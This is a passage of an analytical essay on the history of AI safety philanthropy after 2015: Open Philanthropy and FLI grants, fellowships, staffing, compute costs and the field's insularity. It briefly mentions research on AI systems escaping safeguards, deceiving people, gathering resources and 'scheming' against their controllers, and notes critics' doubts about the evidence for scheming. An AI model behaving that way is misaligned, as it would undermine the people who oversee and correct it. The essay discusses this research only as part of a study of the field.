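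The two explanations can both be partly right. Companies that suddenly wanted safety researchers could hire people whom donors had helped to train, and those people could teach the next recruits. The boom would then have made the early grants more valuable. Or companies with billions of dollars might have trained their own staff within a year or two, and the early grants would have saved them only a little time.

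Neither survey shows which of these possibilities is correct. The answers in 2023 mainly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, before the public had used capable chatbots for long. Asya, who wrote the capacity-building essay, believes people now more often encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more came through effective altruism. If so, the routes the surveys measured are becoming less important just as the field is growing fastest.

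### Records that could settle it

Experience alone does not seem to be enough to compare strategies. In a conversation included in Asya's essay, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes his organisation and the training programme MATS as two philosophies for increasing technical safety research. He knows both well and still thinks it is "very unclear" which has done better.

FLI has the best records for testing its grants. Someone could look up what the 75 or so second-stage applicants do today and compare the winners with those who just missed out, who were also interested enough to write a full proposal. But the numbers are so small that if nine of the 37 winners and four of the 38 losers now worked on safety, the difference could easily be due to chance. Restricting the test to professors would make it weaker still. Including all 300 applicants and their reviewers' scores would help,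 but FLI would have to share confidential proposals or do the work itself.

The useful comparison for the Berkeley centre is with applicants it nearly accepted who then studied elsewhere. Their applications would show who already wanted to work on safety. If most of these applicants now have safety jobs too, the centre was good at choosing people but changed few careers.

To test the industry explanation, researchers need a survey that doesn't start from a funder's contacts. They could randomly sample people who have written safety papers or who work on company safety teams, and ask when each person entered the field, who trained them and who trained their first manager. If the early donors mattered a great deal, many of these histories should lead back to places like FHI, MIRI and the Berkeley centre, even for people who joined after 2022. If companies built the field themselves, most of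 the managers should have come from ordinary machine learning jobs.

Such links would still not prove that the early organisations were necessary, because companies might have promoted other people if the early safety researchers had not been available. A comparison with research on fairness in machine learning would help, because that field grew during the same boom without relying on the same few donors. If it grew as fast as safety research after 2020, the early safety donors could claim much less credit for the size of today's safety field.

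## What did funders do differently afterwards, and why?

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Percy Liang $25,000 for the time he would spend helping it decide whether to give him a much larger grant. A month later it published its assessment of the FLI projects, in which two dozen professors had worked with small grants. In May it awarded Liang $1,337,600, more than five times what he had won from FLI.

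Few later changes are so obviously connected to the 2015 round. Funders seldom explained why they changed their approach, and rapid progress in AI gave them plenty of other reasons to.

### Fewer professors and longer conversations

In his 2017 talk, Dewey described a "really personal, hands-on approach" to academic grants. He wanted to talk to professors and their students at length before anyone settled on a project, because the problems that mattered most to Open Philanthropy were a little unusual and hard to explain. He did not mention the FLI projects, but he had helped run that round, and the April assessment had just raised the worry about relabelling. This experience very likely influenced him.

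The planning grant paid for Liang to take part in the decision, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. Open Philanthropy asked him which problems he planned to work on, why he found them important and how he might make progress. FLI's applicants had answered similar questions, but at first in only 300 to 500 words. A professor who mainly wants the money can write a convincing paragraph about why a problem matters, but will find it harder to sustain weeks of discussion with someone who knows the subject. A planning grant also pays for a little of the time a scientist needs to learn about a new problem before producing any results, which Myers found almost no major funder would support.

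This cost less than 2 percent of the later award, so it would have been worth the money if it had saved Open Philanthropy from even one bad grant in fifty. We don't know whether it did. Dewey mentioned planning grants to several professors, but if nearly all of them went on to get the larger sum, the conversations did little to screen them. A professor hoping for $1.3 million also has more reason to say what a funder wants to hear than one hoping for $150,000.

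Larger grants could also reduce relabelling. According to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the award supported Liang and three graduate students for four years, at about $334,000 a year. The average established academic in the FLI round had about $55,000 a year, an amount small enough to spend on a small part of an existing programme. Three students working on safety have to find enough problems in it for three dissertations, and they can learn from each other. But Liang could still have moved other funds to unrelated work.

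Open Philanthropy (2017) made the largest of the new academic grants outside Berkeley, giving $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila. Of this, $1.6 million was for Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and the rest was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy considered Bengio's group one of the best deep learning laboratories in the world. It had noticed the shortage of deep learning projects in the FLI round, so this grant is another plausible case of a funder correcting an earlier weakness.

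In a forum discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one participant remembered Bengio as fairly dismissive of the subject three years earlier and thought FLI's 2017 conference had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a graduate student who ran meetings about safety at the institute. If these informal recollections are right, the conference and Krueger had persuaded Bengio before the grant, so the money could help someone who already wanted to work on the problem. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* now names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell as prominent researchers who turned their work towards safety.

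Open Philanthropy did not lose interest in academics after 2017. Apart from its grants to the Berkeley centre, its later support included:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's group and McGill | 2017 | $2.4 million over four years |
| Liang, including the planning grant | 2017 | $1.36 million over four years |
| Doctoral students, through the Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2018–2022 | $8.7 million |
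| Liang | 2021 | $1.5 million over three years |
| Mila | After the 2017 grant | $2 million over two years |
| Liang, for a test of AI systems' hacking abilities | After the 2021 grant | $2.9 million |

These grants alone come to about $18.9 million, nearly three times what FLI awarded to all 37 winners in 2015. The second Montreal grant appears in Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research*, and the last grant to Liang appears in its *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*. When Open Philanthropy renewed Liang's support in 2021, it hoped for a "pipeline for younger researchers" as well as technical progress.

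Dewey drew one explicit lesson from Open Philanthropy's early experiments, and it supported funding academics. He had found it easier than expected to identify research that professors thought they could do well and that Open Philanthropy thought would matter, so he was more optimistic about building a technical field than he had been a year before. He also wanted to track the field's growth, because a funder concerned with the long-term future gets very little feedback on whether its grants are helping.

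### A fellowship for doctoral students

The fellowship Dewey was planning in 2017 would let students, rather than professors, decide what to study. A student at the start of a doctorate has no old research programme to relabel, and Dewey thought students would also have more opportunity to explore different problems.

The fellowship was competitive from the start. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* records seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. Open Philanthropy chose eight from more than 175 the next year, and in 2021 it accepted four of 397, or about 1%. It judged applicants partly on their interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. Students can exaggerate that interest as easily as professors can, but a student who has just won five years of funding has less need to please the next funder.

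*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) describes a programme that offered tuition, a stipend of $40,000 a year and up to five years of support, with the chance of an extension. Students who already had funding could also apply if they liked the programme's purpose and community. Accepting these students made it easier to attract the strongest candidates, but it weakened the case that the money changed what fellows did. If a fellow already had a scholarship, the fellowship might mainly save the university money it would have spent on that student anyway.

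Ten students joined in 2020 and eleven in 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. That made 40 fellows in five years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no later classes and gives no reason.

The fellowship may well have ended because the people who ran it left. Ajeya Cotra, who took over the technical grants in late 2022, gives the history in *New roles on my team* (2023). Dewey had started the programme, Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019, and Nick Beckstead later managed them both. All three left in 2021. Asya Bergal, who had worked on the team half-time, kept the fellowship going for a while but then moved to capacity building full-time. The last class was in 2022.

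Open Philanthropy continued to fund doctoral students. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists scholarships for them among the organization's successes, along with grants for researchers who want to move into safety from other careers. The end of the fellowship is therefore poor evidence that staff had concluded that funding students was a mistake. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an account of what became of the 40 fellows, which would have been the best guide for anyone who wanted to repeat the fellowship.

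### FLI's narrower round

FLI funded its second round with what was left of Musk's $10 million pledge. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants averaging $200,000, compared with about $145,000 for the projects in 2015. The smaller total need not reflect disappointment with the first round, since FLI had already committed $6 million of the pledge to that round.

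FLI changed the subject of its grants more deliberately. In 2015 it had paid for work on driverless cars and financial markets, but in 2018 it wanted research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told Conn that the first round had promoted diverse topics and that the new one was more narrowly focused, but she gave no reason. FLI may have seen too much relabelling, or by 2018 it may no longer have needed a broad definition to persuade respectable academics to apply.

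In 2018 the Future of Life Institute issued a narrower call for proposals than in 2015, but it still funded projects close to ordinary AI research. Only five of the ten abstracts in its *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* mention artificial general intelligence by name. The others include work on robots that join unfamiliar teams and on learning what different people want from a self-driving car. This work may well help with more powerful systems, but professors could have pursued it for other reasons, as they could in 2015.

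Stefano Ermon, whose first FLI grant had continued his existing research, won another $100,000. This time he proposed to infer the goals of several people or machines from how they behaved together. This work is closer to the problem of teaching machines what people want, so he moved further towards that problem than his first grant suggests. The change also shows how readily a capable researcher can adapt to a new call for proposals.

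Owain Evans, FLI's other repeat winner, received $225,000 for a project that started from the problem of how a person could supervise a more capable machine. Paul Christiano had suggested doing this with help from earlier versions of the machine. The person would break a hard question into small ones, pass these to the earlier versions and combine their answers. A new machine would then learn to give the combined answer directly, and the process would repeat. The scheme depends on whether hard questions can be broken into mostly independent pieces, so Evans proposed to test this with people in place of the machines.

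FLI also gave $276,000 to Allan Dafoe's governance programme, whose team later left Oxford. Dafoe and Evans together received a quarter of the money. Every recipient had a university affiliation, but some already worked full-time on safety in a dedicated institution, so the round was no clearer a test of funding established academics than the first.

### The Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute began funding doctoral students in 2021, as Open Philanthropy's fellowship was nearing its end. According to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the programme offers five years of tuition, a stipend of $40,000 in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for costs such as travel and computing. The programme is named after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Current doctoral students qualify only if they would otherwise lack funding to work on AI safety,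 a stricter rule than Open Philanthropy's.

FLI's definition of the subject is also much stricter than in 2015. It covers research on catastrophes that could permanently ruin humanity's future, including how to stop AI systems from deceiving people or gathering resources for themselves. Work on keeping driverless cars from crashing counts only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce that larger risk. Dietterich and Ermon both used driverless cars as examples in their 2015 projects, and under the new definition they would have had to explain that connection. FLI has not said that it wrote the definition because of those projects, but a funder worried about relabelling might write one like it.

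Fellows also need a supervisor who will confirm support for their work on existential safety. This protects students from finding, a year into a doctorate, that their professor wants them to work on something else. A researcher who helped review the applications one year found most of them outstanding and noticed that they came from only a few universities. The reviewer concluded that FLI could expand the programme without lowering its standards.

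The published list of fellows shows the same concentration. Six of the 15 are or were at Berkeley, including Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who had already been interns at the safety centre there. This could mean that good candidates elsewhere have not heard of the fellowship, or that it mostly reaches students who have already found a safety group and might have got funding elsewhere. For those students, the fellowship resembles the 2015 grants to people already committed to safety.

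In an online discussion about funding more exploratory doctorates, one critic called it reasonable to require the supervisor's promise, but argued that professors have an incentive to claim an interest in safety if it brings them a student at no cost. FLI keeps a public list of academics interested in AI safety. The critic knew something about a dozen or so of them and guessed that only one or two would happily let a student explore unproven ideas.

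That is a guess, and it sets a higher standard than interest in safety. A professor might want safety research but still expect a student to publish papers on problems that reviewers recognise. Defenders of doctorates in the same discussion pointed out that three to five years of guaranteed funding can give a student time to try two or more risky ideas, provided the supervisor leaves them alone. If the supervisor breaks the promise, a fellow is also in a better position than a student paid from the supervisor's grant, because the fellow brings money to the next supervisor, though changing laboratories is still unpleasant.

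FLI later added a condition to its fellowship. Anyone who accepts the fellowship and, within two years of finishing it, joins a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and not pushing for strong regulation must give half their pay to charity. FLI lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies, and applies the rule even to their safety teams. It considers such a move harmful on balance because of the financial conflicts of interest at these companies, which hardly existed when FLI held its first round. By that standard, the Berkeley centre's former students at OpenAI and DeepMind would be losses to the field, though most counts of safety researchers include them.

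According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, FLI will not take applications to its fellowship programme in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction, and it has no date for a decision. FLI says it is immensely proud of its fellows' achievements, so the pause is not an admission that the programme failed.

### Where the money goes now

Berger and Oehlsen, who lead what is now Coefficient Giving, say that in its early years the organisation supported academic research, set up institutions to study policy, and helped people prepare for careers in the field. Their explanation is that nobody knew whether tighter regulation or faster progress would make catastrophe more or less likely, so it made sense to fund people who disagreed and let them follow their own judgment. They don't describe this period as a choice between two strategies or mention any lesson from comparing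 professors with institutions.

Coefficient Giving's current plans still include both approaches. It supports academic centres and think tanks as homes for researchers, and it has set aside $40 million for an open call for technical safety proposals. The open call returns to the method of the 2015 round, with about six times as much money as FLI awarded. This suggests that the main lesson of 2015 was not that open calls attract people who relabel their work.

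Many of the other recipients did not exist in 2015. The recipients Open Philanthropy lists include Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to escape its safeguards, and Epoch AI, which opened in 2022 and collects data on AI progress. Open Philanthropy also supports MATS, a short programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in safety, though people who apply usually want such a job already.

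A funder in 2015 could not have chosen these organisations over professors, so some of the shift in spending probably reflects having more options rather than a new opinion of universities.

It is harder to say how much goes to each kind of recipient. 22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, counted $28 million in technical grants by October of that year and found that 68 percent went to evaluations, or tests of what AI systems can do. That figure doesn't show who received the money, because an evaluation grant can go to a company, a nonprofit or a professor. Liang's $2.9 million was for an evaluation and came from a special call for tests of AI agents. Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra* puts the size of her programme on that subject at $25 million. If Liang's grant came from that programme, one professor received almost an eighth of its money.

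Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, including universities, nonprofits and individuals. That total is much larger than the technical grants. FLI now makes fewer awards, listing six for its 2024 grant programme and eight for 2025, compared with 37 in 2015.

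### Too few people to make grants

Cotra's history suggests that staffing was an important reason for some of these changes. After the departures in 2021, nobody was in overall charge of Open Philanthropy's technical grants. Karnofsky handled large ones, such as those to Redwood, and Bergal handled small ones. Cotra started in October 2022 and was soon spending all her time on organisations that had lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. She returned to more normal work in late January 2023.

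Funders need staff to hold long conversations with professors. Suppose one person works 50 weeks a year and takes two weeks to investigate each grant, whatever its size. They could make 25 grants a year. At $166,000 each, the average for an established academic in 2015, they would give away about $4 million. To give away $25 million, Cotra's estimate for 2022, they would need to average $1 million per grant. An organisation with a dozen employees can use a grant of that size more easily than most professors can.

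This explanation fits the figures better than a simple shortage does. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra reports that technical grants in 2022 and 2023 were considerably larger in total than in the several years before, though fewer people were making them. The lack of staff did not stop grantmaking, but it would have left little time for small academic grants that needed careful discussion.

Peter Favaloro, who joined the same work later, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical funding. But he also wrote that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund. He was then planning an open call for proposals. Without one, researchers outside the funder's circle may never write the proposals its staff are looking for, so the shortages of grantmakers and proposals could have made each other worse.

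Open Philanthropy had tried an open call once before. Around the end of 2021, Beckstead and Bergal invited proposals on four deep learning topics, as the Alignment Newsletter Podcast reported at the time. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years, and winners might later be able to seek larger, longer grants. The call offered far more than FLI had in 2015, on topics Open Philanthropy had chosen itself. The people who designed it then moved on to other work.

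In its 2025 appeal to other donors, Open Philanthropy admits one clear mistake: it had been slow to act on its belief that better AI systems were making technical safety research more valuable, and was trying to catch up. This lesson from experience concerns how quickly to spend rather than whom to fund.

### Computing, speed and deadlines

The cost of computing is a popular explanation for why safety research left universities. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Less than a decade earlier, a university laboratory could train a language model on a handful of chips. Adam Gleave, the Berkeley graduate who founded FAR AI, thinks academic computer science is not set up to support work at the new scale.

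The need for computing power explains why researchers join companies better than it explains why nonprofits grew, since no safety nonprofit can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model either. Much safety research also uses models that somebody else has trained. Liang's group built its hacking test at Stanford, and developers and governments now regularly use it to check new systems. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, says that many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models. Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics, but the belief can draw researchers away from universities even if it is wrong.

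Salaries probably matter too. The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and grants to professors were unlikely to close that gap.

Researchers outside universities often say that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. But machine learning professors also post their papers online before any conference has reviewed them, which weakens the argument. Other delays in university life are a stronger objection. For example, a professor may have to wait until autumn for a new student, while a nonprofit can hire someone next month.

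Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive make a bigger difference to the value of a doctorate. In 2017 Dewey judged projects by whether they would be useful if it arrived by about 2036. A fellow who started a doctorate in 2018 and finished in five years would have had 13 years left to work before then.

When Berger and Oehlsen wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in June 2033. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031, about two years before that date. A funder who takes such forecasts seriously has good reason to prefer a course lasting a few weeks, or a programme for people who can change jobs now, over funding doctorates.

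However, students do useful work before they graduate. Stephen Casper joined the Buterin fellowship in 2022, and by 2023 he and two other fellows had helped write a long paper on the limitations of training AI with human feedback. A funder who expected a crisis in 2033 could still support a doctorate for the research it produced before it was finished. Forecasts of an earlier crisis may have contributed to FLI's pause, but FLI hasn't said so.

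There may also be less need to pay academics to take an interest. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems at Harvard, told Transformer that safety has become an extremely popular subject and that universities have no shortage of students for it. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. In 2015, grants partly bought professors' willingness to be associated with the subject. If professors no longer need to be paid for that, funders can reasonably spend more on training and organisations.

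### The charge of insularity

The growth of independent organisations has revived Karnofsky's worry about safety groups being isolated from mainstream AI research. Transformer argues that the field has built a parallel world, with its own training programmes, online forums and donors. Researchers often live with, work with and date each other, mostly in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. People move between AI companies, the nonprofits that test their products and the foundations that fund those nonprofits.

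The article gives several examples of what may have gone wrong as a result. One is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network by studying its parts. Many young safety researchers took it up, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and related grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers ignore earlier work and then rediscover its methods, which would mean that donors have paid for some of the same research twice.

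Another example concerns "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against the people who control it. A group of researchers compared studies of scheming to experiments about 50 years ago that tried to teach apes language. The scientists in those experiments badly wanted to see language and sometimes saw more than was there. Most papers on scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors who already expect dangerous AI soon. The researchers who made the comparison take the risk seriously and think that is why the evidence should be better.

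Defenders of the present arrangement have some good replies. A small network is fast, because people can share results and judge each other's work without long introductions. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and one leading machine learning conference condemned reviewers who handed their reviewing to ChatGPT. Safety forums can produce detailed and careful discussion within days, which traditional journals rarely do.

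These replies show that peer review is a weak safeguard, but not that friends are better at finding each other's mistakes. Karnofsky's organisation had this problem with MIRI, whose work hardly anyone outside its circle could judge. Krueger asked safety researchers in 2023 why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy, which is the only one of these reasons that has much to do with urgency.

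Academics are partly to blame. Krueger says that until quite recently most of them dismissed the subject as "very fringe". People whom universities would not hire or take seriously had to meet elsewhere, and by the time professors became interested, the forums and nonprofits worked well enough for their members to stay.

Coefficient Giving replies that it deliberately funds people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen cite two groups of grantees that reached opposite conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons. They also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that challenged their views. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism. That is to its credit, but it means that one of the field's more thorough critics depends on the same donor as many of the groups it criticises. Open Philanthropy has asked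 for more independent funders, partly to correct its blind spots.

Sending more money to universities would help only if it reached people outside this circle. A Berkeley student who has interned at the safety centre, won a safety fellowship and published with other fellows may hear much the same opinions as someone at a nonprofit, despite being in academia. Dietterich and Veloso were more useful as outsiders because they had reputations to protect among people who did not care about AI risk.
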